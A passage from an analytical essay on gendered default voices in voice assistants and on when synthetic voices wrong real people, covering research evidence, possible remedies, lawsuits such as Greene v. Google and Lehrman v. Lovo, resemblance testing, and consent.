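Only one of the figures Vijeyarasa cites compares genders. In a 2023 experiment, 18% of interactions with a female-embodied agent focused on sex, compared with 10% for a male one and 2% for a robot without a gender. A female appearance seems to attract more sexual talk, but the gap between the robot and the male agent was as large as the gap between the male and female agents, so looking human may matter as much as looking female. These agents also had bodies, and a voice alone may have a weaker effect.

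Lima and Morisseau argue in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (2025) that it is unknown how much people insult voice assistants, because Apple, Amazon and Google do not release their customers' conversations. Researchers have mostly written the insults themselves to see how assistants respond. Some real insults may be playful, and Amazon's stores offer free add-ons that make Alexa insult its user for fun. In 2008, De Angeli and Brahnam studied conversations with a chatbot called Jabberwacky and found that users insulted it far more often, and more aggressively, than people insult each other. They concluded that the users knew their words were harmless.

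### From machines to women

Insulting Siri doesn't hurt Siri, so the argument that female default voices harm women depends on a link between how people treat assistants and how they treat, or at least think of, women.

West and colleagues base their case mainly on learned associations. They cite Calvin Lai, a Harvard researcher on unconscious bias, who says that people's gender associations depend on how often they encounter them. By that reasoning, each request to a female-voiced assistant would strengthen the link between women and serving. They also cite the sociologist Safiya Noble, who thinks that commands to such assistants teach people, particularly children, that women should respond on demand. Both claims are plausible extrapolations from research on bias, but neither is based on measured effects of assistants. West and colleagues recommended that researchers examine whether gendered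 assistants influence how men and women behave, acknowledging that this evidence was missing in 2019.

In their essay, West and colleagues conclude that some people mistake assistants for women in technology, but the survey evidence for this comes from only about one respondent in a hundred, and some of them may have been joking. In the 2018 survey, by the software company LivePerson, 8.3% of respondents said they could name a female leader in technology. Half of these then gave a name, and a quarter of those who did named Siri or Alexa.

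There is better evidence that behaviour towards machines can affect behaviour towards people, but it doesn't concern gender. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments with 4,171 American adults. Each participant first played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner described as either a bot or a human, though the partner was a simple program in both cases. They then played with a new partner, who was a real person.

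In the first experiment, participants who had been told they were playing a bot cooperated less with the real person afterwards, with an odds ratio of 0.48. For someone who would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time, the rate would fall to about 42%. Participants also cooperated more with the real person if the first partner had copied their previous moves (tit for tat) than if it had moved at random. If the first partner had always defected, they cooperated less and less as the rounds went on.

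The researchers did not vary the partner's gender. Their results show that behaviour towards a bot can carry over to people, but not that commanding a female-voiced assistant changes how anyone treats women. Dealing with a bot was also enough in itself to lower cooperation, so replacing its female voice with a male one might not prevent the effect.

Studies of abuse itself are no more conclusive. Lima and Morisseau describe a 2018 study in which people who were abusive towards robots also tended to be abusive in their ordinary tweets. The researchers attributed both kinds of abuse to a general antisocial tendency, which would mean that neither caused the other. In research on sexist jokes, however, men who were already hostile towards women expressed more support for the existing relations between the sexes after hearing the jokes. Lima and Morisseau think a similar effect is most likely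 when other people are listening, because they may take an insult to an assistant as a comment on real women. On this reasoning, a smart speaker in a family kitchen is more of a concern than a phone used alone.

Testing the claim properly would require giving people male- or female-voiced assistants at random, then comparing their attitudes to women months or years later. Google is well placed to run such a study because it has already assigned voices at random to a very large number of users.

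Critics can also object to female defaults without claiming that they change people's behaviour. Lima and Morisseau point out that an assistant's replies reflect what its developers consider acceptable. If companies give female voices to machines that take orders and male voices to machines that give them, they present service as women's natural role. People can reasonably find that disrespectful, just as they might object to a hotel that hired only women as cleaners and only men as managers, without having to prove that it made guests more sexist. This argument depends mostly on the pattern of voices across products, which is well documented for the 2010s.

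### What users prefer

Companies have defended female voices by saying that customers like them. West and colleagues report that Amazon and Apple cited academic research on this point. They also report that Amazon's own research found women's voices more "sympathetic and pleasant", and so more likely to encourage people to use a device and buy things through it.

Some other studies that West and colleagues cite, however, found that most people prefer low-pitched, masculine speech, and others that people prefer voices of the opposite sex. Another found that listeners like a male voice for authoritative statements and a female one for help. If this last result is right, the preference partly reflects the stereotype that critics object to. In the late 1990s, BMW recalled a car in Germany because many drivers had complained about taking directions from a "woman". Few people today would think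 those complaints were a good reason to keep women's voices out of cars.

*The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five randomised field experiments on how well different voices persuade customers. Chatbots made 123,946 outbound calls in voices that varied in apparent gender, apparent age and tone, and with different phrasings of the message. No voice was best in every situation. Gentle and stern tones worked better than a coquettish one, and plain statements worked better than questions. Apparent age had no overall effect, and gender mattered only in combination with tone. The results also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether it was a weekday.

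Neither these calls nor the phone experiment on political persuasion supports the idea that a female voice generally works better. A company would probably lose little by dropping a female default, although neither project measured how much people enjoy using an assistant over several years. Users who prefer a female voice can choose one, so their preference doesn't require a female default.

A small change to a set-up screen is cheap, so it is reasonable even if the harm to women is uncertain. Vijeyarasa's proposals would need stronger evidence, because she wants the law to treat gendered harm as high-risk, require gender-based impact assessments and penalise companies that can't show they have minimised the harm. She acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act will not treat most assistants as high-risk.

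### Comparing the remedies

Companies could change the default in several ways, or keep it and change how the assistant responds to abuse.

| Remedy | What it would fix | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice with no default | The company no longer picks a gender for its users | Most users might still pick a female voice |
| Random assignment | Female voices no longer dominate, even among people who never change their settings | Some users get a voice they dislike |
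| Ambiguous voice | The gender cue becomes weaker | Many listeners hear a gender anyway, and may trust the voice less |
| Male default | Women's voices are no longer tied to serving | Women's voices disappear from the product |
| Changed manner of response | The assistant no longer rewards abuse | The default remains, and users may resent a lecture |

Requiring users to choose a voice suits phones and smart speakers, which people have to set up anyway. How the menu describes the voices also matters. When Samsung launched its assistant Bixby, it tagged the female voice "chipper" and "cheerful" and the male one "assertive" and "confident", but it later removed the tags. West and colleagues recommend plain "male" and "female" labels, though Apple's menu uses numbers instead.

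Random assignment works better where users cannot choose, as on a company's phone line. If the line used male and female voices equally, callers would hear both in the same role. Random assignment would also affect people who never change their settings, whereas requiring them to choose would leave the old association in place if most of them picked a female voice out of habit.

A gender-ambiguous voice is a less dependable alternative. West and colleagues cite surveys in which people often said they would prefer a gender-neutral assistant. But most of Mooshammer and Etzrodt's listeners still heard a gender in such a voice, and participants in the Dresden experiment trusted it less. In the game run by Bazazi and colleagues, people also exploited partners labelled non-binary or genderless about as often as female ones. Another possibility is a voice that sounds plainly artificial. In 2019,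 Alibaba's assistant AliGenie had a cartoonish voice that was not obviously male or female.

A male default would not end gender stereotyping. West and colleagues note that the languages in which Siri had a male default are mostly spoken in countries where men and boys have historically worked as household servants. Commentators suggested instead that users there wanted a more authoritative voice. If they were right, a male default may replace a stereotype about women with one about men.

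The most direct way to deal with abuse is to change how assistants respond to it, and companies have already done much of this. In 2017, the news site Quartz tested the leading assistants with insults and sexual remarks. Alexa thanked users for the "feedback" when they called it a "slut", and Siri told them to stop only after they repeated certain sexual remarks eight times. When Brookings repeated the test in 2020, Siri refused to respond to the insult and Google Assistant asked the user not to talk to it that way.

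In 2022, Unilever's beauty brand Lux released an add-on that made assistants answer sexist insults with insults of their own. In 2024, Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid released one that made Alexa explain why a comment was sexist. Lima and Morisseau expect such replies to backfire, because people who feel controlled often do the opposite of what they are told. They cite a study of 1,486 Chinese students who reacted badly to overtly positive portrayals of a gender, although those portrayals were not replies to abuse. But they also mention a study in which girls found a robot more credible when it responded to abuse in a feminist way, and boys became less biased. A brief refusal seems the safest option, since it neither rewards the user nor lectures them.

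Changing an assistant's replies doesn't alter the rest of its manner. West and colleagues report that female versions of assistants have used vaguer quantities ("a few" instead of a number) and more personal pronouns than male versions. Charles Hannon, who studies voice interfaces, links frequent use of "I" both to women and to people of lower status. A company could give all its voices the same script, but tone also matters. Ross and colleagues concluded that sexualised voices on a popular commercial platform reinforce social biases because they conform to a clichéd idea of an attractive voice.

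These remedies can be combined. A product with a set-up screen can ask the user to choose a voice, a phone line can assign one at random, and both can refuse abuse in the same few words whichever voice they use.

### Objections to the remedies

Some feminist critics object to comparing insults to Alexa with the harassment of women. Erscoi and colleagues, quoted by Lima and Morisseau, call this "diminishment via false equivalence" because it makes real abuse seem as trivial as swearing at a device. In 2019, when the makers of a computer-generated Instagram influencer published a video about a sexual assault on "her", many viewers found it exploitative. The objection to false equivalence counts against replies in which an assistant presents itself as a victim, but not against changing the default voice.

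Lima and Morisseau also worry that a new voice or a sharper reply is an easy way for a company to look progressive. In a 2023 survey by the Fawcett Society, a British charity, 72% of women in technology jobs had experienced sexism at work. UNESCO connects this problem to the design of assistants, arguing that teams with more women would be less likely to build flirtatious ones. That seems plausible, but the essay's evidence is mostly that male-dominated teams built the existing assistants. A company can also change a default voice without waiting for its workforce to change.

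Replacing Alexa's voice with a male or ambiguous one could repeat an older exclusion. Lady Science's *Talking Like a "Princess"* points out that synthetic speech has historically represented adult, white, male and cisgender speakers by default, because its designers modelled it on themselves. The female assistants of the 2010s put women's voices into hundreds of millions of devices, though almost always in a subordinate role.

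Companies could respond by giving female voices more authority. In *Bitching Betty Speaks*, Bell describes a fighter-jet warning system whose calm, motherly voice orders the pilot to pull up, and the pilot has every reason to obey. Female voices could also confirm financial transactions or explain a diagnosis. Preece's results suggest that listeners may be harder to persuade in such cases, as they were when a female voice took a position at odds with stereotype. But a company that kept female voices out of such roles for that reason would help preserve the stereotype.

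The erasure objection is strongest against a male default, or against making a gender-ambiguous voice the only one. It is weak against requiring users to choose a voice or assigning one at random, because both keep female voices in use. Adding an ambiguous voice to the others does not erase women, and it gives non-binary users an option that may sound more like them.

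## When a synthetic voice counts as a real person's voice

A stock voice may sound to listeners like a particular person, who may never have worked for the company that sells it and may learn of the likeness from a friend. Resemblance is likeness between a synthetic voice and a real person's voice, whether or not anybody recorded that person. It can arise in four ways, and whether anyone has done wrong depends partly on which one it was.

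The maker may clone the voice from the person's own recordings. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), a law firm's summary of the case, describes two voice actors' claim that Lovo, a company that sells synthetic speech, asked them for recordings for research only, then sold clones of their voices as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". If so, Lovo wronged them even if no customer recognised them, because it broke the terms on which they had agreed to record.

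The maker may instead hire a soundalike, an actor who imitates the person. This uses none of the person's recordings, but the maker may still wrongly profit from a reputation it did not earn, or mislead the audience into thinking the person has endorsed a product.

A voice may also resemble someone by accident. This is hard to call wrong at first, since nobody took anything or meant to evoke anyone. It could become wrong later if the company learns that many customers think they are hearing that person and keeps profiting from the mistake.

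Finally, a system may evoke a person when a user types that person's name. Here the user picks the target, and the company's share of the blame depends on how it designed the system to handle names.

Outsiders usually can't tell which of these happened, because a clone, a good imitation and a chance resemblance can sound the same. Much of the argument in the disputes below is about how the maker arrived at the voice.

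### Bette Midler and the hired soundalike

In the mid-1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler to perform one of her songs in a television commercial. Her agent refused, so the agency, which had a licence to use the song, hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like the record as she could. Midler sued, and in 1988 a federal appeals court let her claim go to trial.

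Copyright did not help Midler, because it allows one performer to imitate another's recording as exactly as possible, as Judge Charles Breyer recounts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026). But the appeals court held that a voice is "more personal than any work of authorship" and that copyright does not cover it. California's publicity statute did not help either, because the judges read it as covering only a person's actual voice. Midler's claim rested on the state's common law, the rules that judges have developed case by case. The judges limited such claims to cases where someone deliberately imitates a distinctive, widely known voice to sell a product.

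The agency had some grounds for its position, because the backing singer used her own voice and a broad right against imitation could let a star control a whole style of singing. The court's conditions address much of this objection. A singer who happens to sound like Midler is not imitating her, and nobody can profit from imitating a singer the public doesn't know. The agency's request to Midler also counted against it, because a company that is refused by a particular singer and then orders a copy can hardly claim that any good voice would have done.

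### Scarlett Johansson and "Sky"

OpenAI's 2024 dispute with the actor Scarlett Johansson looks similar at first. Johansson had voiced an AI companion in the film *Her*. OpenAI asked her to voice ChatGPT, and she declined. When the company demonstrated a new version of ChatGPT that May, many people thought one of its stock voices, Sky, sounded like her. She called it "eerily similar" to her own voice, according to KSL's *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted the word "her" on the day of the demonstration. OpenAI withdrew the voice about a week later, and Altman apologised.

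The company said in its defence that Sky was the natural speaking voice of another professional actress, whom it had cast before approaching Johansson. If so, the order of events was the reverse of that in Midler's case, and the resemblance may have been accidental. Altman's post suggests that he welcomed the association with the film, but a company can want its product to remind people of a film about an AI companion without telling an actress to copy the star.

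The other actress was also affected, because OpenAI stopped using the voice she had given it when a more famous woman sounded like her. If resemblance alone were a wrong, famous people would in effect own the voices of everyone who sounds like them. Johansson's complaint therefore depends heavily on what OpenAI told the casting team and the actress, which the public record doesn't settle.

### David Greene and NotebookLM

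Google's NotebookLM turns a user's documents into a podcast with two synthetic hosts, one male and one female. In autumn 2024, a former colleague emailed David Greene, who had hosted the American radio programme *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade, to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice* (2026) reports that Greene had never heard of the product. When he listened, he was "completely freaked out" by how much the male host sounded like him, including the "uhhs" and "likes" he had spent years trying to suppress.

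Greene sued in January 2026. His lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner allege in the *Complaint* (2026) that Google trained its system on his broadcasts and deliberately made the host sound like him "regardless of the precise technical means used". They cite listeners, including a commentator at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, who wrote that the host sounded "eerily like" Greene. They also hired a forensic company to compare the two voices with software.

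Google replied that the allegations are baseless and that it had hired a professional actor for the voice. Other listeners have thought it sounded like Leo Laporte, a former technology podcaster, or the hosts of the comedy podcast *Armchair Expert*. Adam Eisgrau of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Greene may win if a jury finds the voice "fully" his, but may lose if it is a typical presenter's delivery that a model learned from a large body of speech.

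Google first tried to move the case to federal court. It argued that Greene's complaint was really about copying recordings, which would make it a copyright matter, and that Midler's case was different because a person had done the imitation. Judge Breyer rejected both arguments in July 2026 and sent the case back to state court. He wrote that Greene was complaining about the system's output, and that copying was at most the means of producing it. He contrasted this with an older case in which the only alleged misuse was a record company's use of a sample of a singer's song. A recording can contain a whole performance but not a whole voice, because a voice can go on to say new things. He also read the Midler ruling as covering voice imitation in general, whether by a person or a machine.

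Google then filed a demurrer in the state court, arguing that Greene would have no legal claim even if every fact he alleged were true. A judge overruled it in October 2026, as Coats (2026) reports in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*. Greene can now try to prove his allegations, but no court has found that the voice is his or that Google meant it to be.

If Google's account of the actor is true, Greene's case is harder to win but not hopeless. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Greene need not prove that Google trained on his voice or that the two voices are identical, but would have to show that enough listeners mistake the voice for his to affect his reputation or his chances of earning money from his voice. But under the appeals court's reasoning in Midler's case, his claim under the publicity statute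 would probably fail if Google didn't use his actual voice, and his common-law claim would require deliberate imitation. Google's instructions to the actor, if there was one, may therefore matter more than how similar the voices sound.

### Kenjiro Tsuda and TikTok

Kenjiro Tsuda is a Japanese voice actor known for his deep voice and for playing Kento Nanami in the animated series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. An anonymous TikTok account with more than 200,000 followers posted more than 180 videos about urban legends and the paranormal, narrated by a synthetic voice that many viewers thought sounded like his. Amber V (2026), in *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed*, puts the account's income at roughly $3,000 to $4,700 a month. Tsuda sued TikTok to have the videos removed.

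TikTok argued in its defence that the narrator had a "generic male voice". Before the verdict, The Straits Times' *Japanese anime actor fights TikTok over AI voice cloning* (2026) reported the company's argument that any similarity to Tsuda was subjective at best. TikTok also questioned whether he was famous nationwide, and said it had only provided a forum for users' creative work. The person behind the account had written on another website that the AI had learned from a friend's voice.

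Even if that last explanation is true, it might not excuse the account, which called itself "Nanami" and had a profile picture resembling Tsuda's character. The name and picture encouraged viewers to hear Tsuda in a voice they might otherwise have thought was just deep. His lawyers argued that the videos had little original substance and drew viewers only because of the voice.

On 30 September 2026, the Tokyo District Court became the first Japanese court to recognise publicity rights in voices. Japan has no statute that protects voices, but the Supreme Court of Japan's *2009 (Ju) 2056* (2012) had recognised publicity rights in names and portraits. Under that judgment, using them without permission is unlawful if the sole purpose is to exploit their power to attract customers. Judge Aya Takahashi of the district court extended this reasoning to voices. She said that a voice, like a portrait,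 symbolises an individual's personality, and that using one with the obvious intention of exploiting its commercial appeal infringes publicity rights. A Justice Ministry panel had reached a similar view in August, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Panel OKs Protection of Right of Voice*.

The court nevertheless dismissed Tsuda's claim. The account and its videos were already gone, and TikTok said it no longer held the data, so the court found nothing left to delete. Reports differ on how much the court decided. KSL presents the judge's remarks as if they applied to the use of Tsuda's voice. The Tokyo Ticker, a newsletter on Japanese intellectual property, writes in *Your voice is not a genre* (2026) that the court did not decide whether the videos had infringed his rights. The newsletter's version fits the outcome better, since the court did not need to decide whether the two voices were alike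 if there was nothing to delete. TikTok's argument about a generic male voice may therefore still be unresolved.

### Typing a musician's name into Suno

Musicians including Jason Isbell have brought a proposed class action in a federal court in Massachusetts against Suno, an app that generates songs from written prompts. They say that a user can type an artist's name and get songs, descriptions and cover art that evoke that artist. They are suing under the right-of-publicity laws of more than a dozen states, which let people control the commercial use of their name, image or voice.

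According to The Tokyo Ticker's summary, Suno replied that the prompt is the user's act, not the company's. Suno also said that it replaces artists' names with genre descriptions, that its training data has no field for the artist's name, and that the law does not let anyone own a style.

On 24 November 2026, the musicians filed an amended complaint with 16 more acts, including The Chicks. The next day, the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss "in light of the amended complaint", only because the motion addressed the complaint that the musicians had since replaced. Suno can make the same arguments again.

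Its strongest argument is a factual claim that researchers could test. They could generate one set of songs from an artist's name and another from the genre description that Suno says it substitutes, then ask fans which set sounds like the artist. If fans can't tell the sets apart, the name is working as shorthand for a genre. If they reliably pick the songs made from the name, information about the artist beyond the genre description is affecting the output.

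The amended complaint also covers a newer model that Suno says it trained only on licensed music. Even if that is true, a licence to copy recordings doesn't answer the musicians' main objection, which is that the songs evoke them and Suno profits from it. Judge Breyer also distinguished between a model's input and its output in Greene's case. But a song can evoke an artist through style alone, with their typical chords and subject matter and a voice nobody would mistake for theirs. An ordinary imitator does much the same, and it is difficult to see how musicians could forbid that without forbidding a great deal of music.

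### Testing resemblance with listeners

Publicity disputes depend on what an audience hears, so the most relevant test is to ask an audience. Messages from friends are a poor substitute, because people who heard Greene in the NotebookLM host had a reason to write to him and those who heard Laporte did not. The number of messages also depends on how many people know the voice. *Morning Edition* had about 13 million listeners while Greene was a host. If all of them had tried NotebookLM and only one in a thousand had noticed a likeness, 13,000 people could have told him so.

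A fairer test would play short, unnamed clips of the synthetic host, Greene and several similar presenters to people who know Greene's voice well. Listeners would say whether they recognised each speaker and, if so, who it was. The question has to be open, because asking "Does this sound like David Greene?" tells people whom to listen for.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of listeners name Greene when they hear the synthetic host. If only 5% name him when they hear the other presenters, the host evokes him in particular. If 25% do, listeners are mostly responding to a public-radio manner that he shares with his colleagues. Greene's lawyers quote an early reviewer of NotebookLM who wrote that it had the flow of a "typical NPR explainer", but that compares it to the network that broadcasts *Morning Edition*, so it supports Greene less than they suggest.

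The result of even a good listening test depends on whom the researchers recruit, since people who have never heard Greene cannot recognise him. Context also affects what people hear, so a podcast format may bring a podcaster to mind, just as the account's name and picture brought Tsuda to mind. Listeners can't tell how the maker produced the voice. They might be equally sure it was Greene's whether it came from his broadcasts or from an actor who happens to talk like him.

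### Testing resemblance with software

Speaker verification software can compare voices without relying on anyone's memory. Greene's lawyers report that the forensic company rated its confidence in a match between his voice and the synthetic host's at 53% to 60%, on a scale from −100% to 100%. The company treats anything above 50% as relatively strong evidence that two samples come from one speaker. It found little or no similarity between the synthetic host and other NPR presenters, and its chief executive concluded that Google had trained the model on Greene's voice.

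The score supports a resemblance, but it is much weaker evidence of the cause, because an actor with a voice like Greene's could score just as high. Listeners had already singled Greene out because he sounded like the host, so the score is not independent of their reports and was likely to be fairly high however Google made the voice. Comparing him with a handful of colleagues is a weak control, since most of them may sound quite unlike him. A better control would be to score several thousand American men of about his age with similar accents and see how many also exceed 50%.

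The size of the population matters more than it might seem. Suppose a verification system has a false-match rate of one in 1,000, meaning one false alarm in every 1,000 comparisons between different people. That sounds strict. In a country of 330 million people, a synthetic voice would then match

330,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 330,000 people

Possibly nobody on the list had anything to do with the synthetic voice. If the software also matched the one person whose recordings the maker used, the chance that any given person on the list was the source would be about one in 330,000, based on the match alone.

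Some of those people will be famous. If a national audience would know 5,000 people's voices (a made-up figure), a new stock voice would match five of them by chance on average, and would have a more than 99% chance of matching at least one. A stricter threshold, with one false match in a million, would cut the number of matches nationwide to 330, but the software would reject more pairs of recordings that do come from the same person. The calculation also treats everyone as equally likely to match, but in practice matches would cluster among people of the same sex, age and accent. A voice chosen because it sounds pleasantly ordinary probably matches more people than most voices do.

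Verification software also largely misses accent and intonation, which listeners notice. Greene's complaint is partly about cadence and mannerisms, which the software may hardly have measured. In Midler's case, a modern system might well have told the two singers apart because their vocal tracts differed, but the audience thought they were hearing Midler, as the advertiser intended. A low similarity score is therefore no defence for someone who hired a good mimic.

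Listener tests are best suited to showing whether a synthetic voice reminds people of a particular person. Software may help show whether the maker used that person's recordings, but the maker's own training files, casting notes and contracts are usually better evidence than a software score.

### Why intent, fame and recognition carry weight

The false-match figures explain why courts require more than resemblance. If resemblance were enough, every stock voice would infringe the rights of hundreds of thousands of people, and nobody could sell one, not even the actor whose natural voice it was. Intent distinguishes the person the maker set out to evoke from everyone else who sounds similar. It also leaves evidence that doesn't depend on how listeners judge the voice, such as a refused offer, an instruction to imitate, a character's name on an account or an artist's name in a prompt.

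However, a rule based only on intent would be easy to evade. A company could ask a casting agency for "warm, thoughtful, public radio" and choose the candidate who sounded most like Greene without ever writing his name. It could also release a voice without intending any resemblance, hear from thousands of customers that it sounds like somebody, and keep it because they like the resemblance. Knowing about the resemblance then partly substitutes for intent. It seems reasonable to expect such a company to run a listening test and, if people are confused, to change the voice or say clearly that it isn't that person's. Withdrawing the voice at the first complaint, as OpenAI did, is safer for the company but harms the actor who supplied it.

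Fame matters because publicity rights protect the power to attract customers, and an unknown voice has little of that power. This is why TikTok disputed that Tsuda was famous, and why Grimmelmann asks whether ordinary users would recognise Greene. Voice actors often do badly for the same reason. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that they are rarely public figures even when their voices are familiar, and that many have signed contracts allowing a wide range of uses.

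But people also describe harms that aren't commercial. Greene was troubled that a voice like his could lend credibility to conspiracy theories. Judge Takahashi's comparison of a voice to a portrait concerns the person as well as the market. According to The Straits Times, the Japanese ministry's guidelines treat a voice as covered by both publicity rights and rights against unauthorised use of a person's likeness. The likeness rights don't obviously require fame. A private person may object to having their face on a stranger's advertisement, and a voice seems no different.

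A synthetic voice usually harms a real person only if listeners recognise it as theirs. Otherwise, it can't lose them a licensing deal or make them seem to have said something they never said. The exception is cloning from recordings, where the maker may have wronged the speaker before anyone heard the result.

### A voice that only a family knows

A family might hear their late father in the stock voice on a bank's phone line, though he was never famous and nobody outside the family notices. If the bank's supplier made the voice from recordings of him that it took from the internet, the family would have a serious complaint, but a publicity claim might fail because his voice had no commercial value. Their recognition would also be good evidence that the voices are alike, since they know his voice far better than any radio audience knows a presenter's.

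If the supplier recorded a consenting actor, the family's distress is just as real, but it is hard to say that anyone wronged them. With 330,000 chance matches for a single voice, some families will be in this position whichever voice the bank picks. Publicity law doesn't help here, but the bank can easily do the decent thing and let the caller switch to another voice without having to explain why.

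Small audiences matter more when someone intends to deceive them. A voice that only a family recognises is useless to an advertiser, but it is enough for a fraudster who wants money from that family. This wrong is impersonation, and it can be done to people who aren't famous.

### A voice blended from many speakers

A developer can also make a stock voice by blending many speakers' embeddings. Simple arithmetic shows how close the blend stays to each of them. If n people contribute equally, and each pair of them has a similarity score of r, the blend's score with any one contributor is

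√((1 + (n − 1) · r) / n)

| Speakers in the blend | Score with each, if the speakers are unrelated (r = 0) | Score with each, if they are somewhat alike (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The formula assumes that the synthesiser reproduces the blended embedding exactly and that the verification software measures voices in the same way, so real scores will differ. Still, the table shows that a blend of two people remains close to both, and either could have grounds to say that it sounds like them. Adding more people reduces the likeness, but if their voices are already similar, the likeness levels off instead of disappearing. A blend of a hundred American radio presenters would still sound somewhat like each of them, and like many presenters whose voices were not used.

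No individual has a good claim to the type that remains, Eisgrau's archetypal presenter. Greene and his listeners might be unable to tell a voice of that type from one that Google had modelled on him alone.

Blending voices is not a defence in itself. A developer who adjusts the weights until the result sounds like a particular star has made a soundalike, with the same intent as an agency that hires a mimic. A blend made without that aim can still match someone who did not contribute to it by chance, as any voice can. The contributors may have a complaint even if nobody can hear them in the result, because whether it was fair to use their recordings depends on what they had agreed to.

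## Consent to the use of a voice

The speakers whose recordings are combined into a blended voice agreed to be recorded, but probably not to have their voices used in a product. Using a voice involves several separate acts, and a person can reasonably agree to one and refuse another.

| What the speaker agrees to | What that leaves open |
|---|---|
| Being recorded | Who may use the recording, and for what |
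| Training a model on the recording | Whether the model may speak in that person's voice |
| Making a clone | What the clone may say, and where |
| One kind of use | Other uses, including words the person would refuse to say |
| Resale to customers | What those customers may do with the voice |
| Use for now | Whether the company must stop if the person asks |
| Use during their lifetime | Who decides after their death, and for how long |

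Voice actors charged separately for some uses of a recording long before voice cloning. On Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, the basic price of a voice-over covered most purposes, but buyers paid more to promote a product and still more to use the recording in broadcast or internet commercials. Judge J. Paul Oetken describes these terms in his ruling on the dispute between two voice actors and the speech company Lovo (Oetken (2025), in *Opinion and Order*).

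Those prices are for jobs where the actor reads a script and can turn it down. With a clone, the actor doesn't get that chance. One of Lovo's founders promoted cloned voices by saying that customers could make them say anything, including things the person had never said. An actor who won't advertise gambling therefore needs a contract that limits what the clone may say, as well as where it may appear.

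James Earl Jones, the voice of Darth Vader in the *Star Wars* films, agreed to let a company recreate the character's voice from old recordings. In 2025, the year after he died, the game *Fortnite* added a Vader who could hold conversations, with the support of Jones's family. Players soon got the character to swear, and the makers quickly changed the software. Jones had approved the voice for lines that other people would write, and it is doubtful that his consent covered lines generated by software.

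### Lehrman v. Lovo

The two actors who sued Lovo, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, had limited in writing what the buyer could do with their recordings. In May 2020, an anonymous Fiverr user hired Lehrman for $1,200 to record scripts for "research purposes". Lehrman asked for a guarantee that nobody would use them for anything else or rearrange them, and the user gave it. A user had paid Sage $400 to record scripts described as tests for radio advertisements that would stay inside the company. Lovo's lawyers later identified Lehrman's client as a Lovo employee, and the actors allege that Sage's client was a founder. In 2023 they heard a podcast with a narrator who sounded exactly like Lehrman.

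Lovo replied that it had full permission, that the two voices had hardly sold, and that it had removed them. The actors dispute that Lovo removed the voices. In July 2025, Oetken decided which of their claims could continue, assuming for that purpose that their account was true.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues | Chat messages can form a written contract that limits use |
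| New York's law on commercial use of a voice | Continues | A clone counts as the person's voice, even under an invented name |
| New York's consumer protection laws | Continues | Lovo may have misled customers about the rights it was selling |
| Copyright: playing Sage's recording to investors | Continues | Lovo used the recording itself |
| Copyright: training | Dismissed, but the actors may try again | Their complaint never explained what training involves |
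| Copyright: speech from the clones | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording doesn't prevent imitation of its sound |
| Federal trademark and false advertising law | Dismissed | Lovo had advertised the voices as clones |

Contract law gives the actors a remedy against Lovo but not against its customers, who promised them nothing. New York's Civil Rights Law can also apply to the customers, because it requires written consent from a living person before anyone uses their voice for advertising or trade, even if that person isn't famous. The actors still have to show that people recognise them in the clones, which is easier when the maker has boasted of how close its copies are.

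*New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025), a summary by the law firm Skadden, explains that the consumer protection claims survived because New York's rules cover more kinds of misrepresentation than federal law does. A company that sells "all commercial rights" in a voice without holding them may wrong the buyer as well as the speaker. A legal blog post, *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025), treats the case as a warning to companies that fail to make proper contracts with freelancers.

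### Property, privacy and dignity

There are at least three reasons to think that people should control their own voices, and they lead to different rules.

If a voice is property, it is an asset the speaker has built up, as Bette Midler built up hers, and others shouldn't profit from it without paying. If the concern is privacy, using a voice without permission intrudes on the person, whether or not the voice is worth anything. The argument from dignity is that people express themselves through speech, and a clone can make someone appear to hold views they reject.

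| | Property | Privacy | Dignity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Heirs receive the right with the rest of the estate | The right ends at death | Relatives may defend the person's memory but don't own the voice |
| Sale | The owner can sell every future use | The person can permit a use but can't sell the right itself | The person can permit a use and later change their mind |
| Parody | Needs an exception, because it uses someone's asset | Mostly allowed, if it reveals nothing private | Allowed unless it degrades the person or deceives listeners |

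Actual laws mix the three. New York's courts never recognised a general right of privacy, so the legislature passed a statute to protect people's privacy. It covered only the living, so in 2021 the legislature added a separate provision for digital replicas of the dead. Lovo argued that this addition showed the law didn't cover replicas of the living. Oetken disagreed, because New York's highest court had already accepted that a computer-generated image could be a living person's portrait. He also quoted an earlier judgment that the statute protects a person's identity and not merely a property interest.

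Indian courts have reached a similar result without a dedicated statute, according to the magazine of WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. In 2010, a court ruled against sellers of dolls that looked like the singer Daler Mehndi and sang lines from his songs. The court relied on both the right of publicity and the rule against misleading buyers about who endorses a product.

The three grounds conflict most sharply when an unknown actor sells every future use of their voice for a few hundred dollars. On the property view, the sale is valid even if it was a bad deal. On the dignity view, the actor should be able to cancel it, since nobody can foresee everything a clone might say over several decades. Dignity seems the better basis for deciding what a clone may say, and property for deciding who receives the fees. An actor could then sell a voice for audiobooks, leave the income to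 a daughter, and still refuse to let the clone narrate propaganda.

### Free speech and the difficulty of removal

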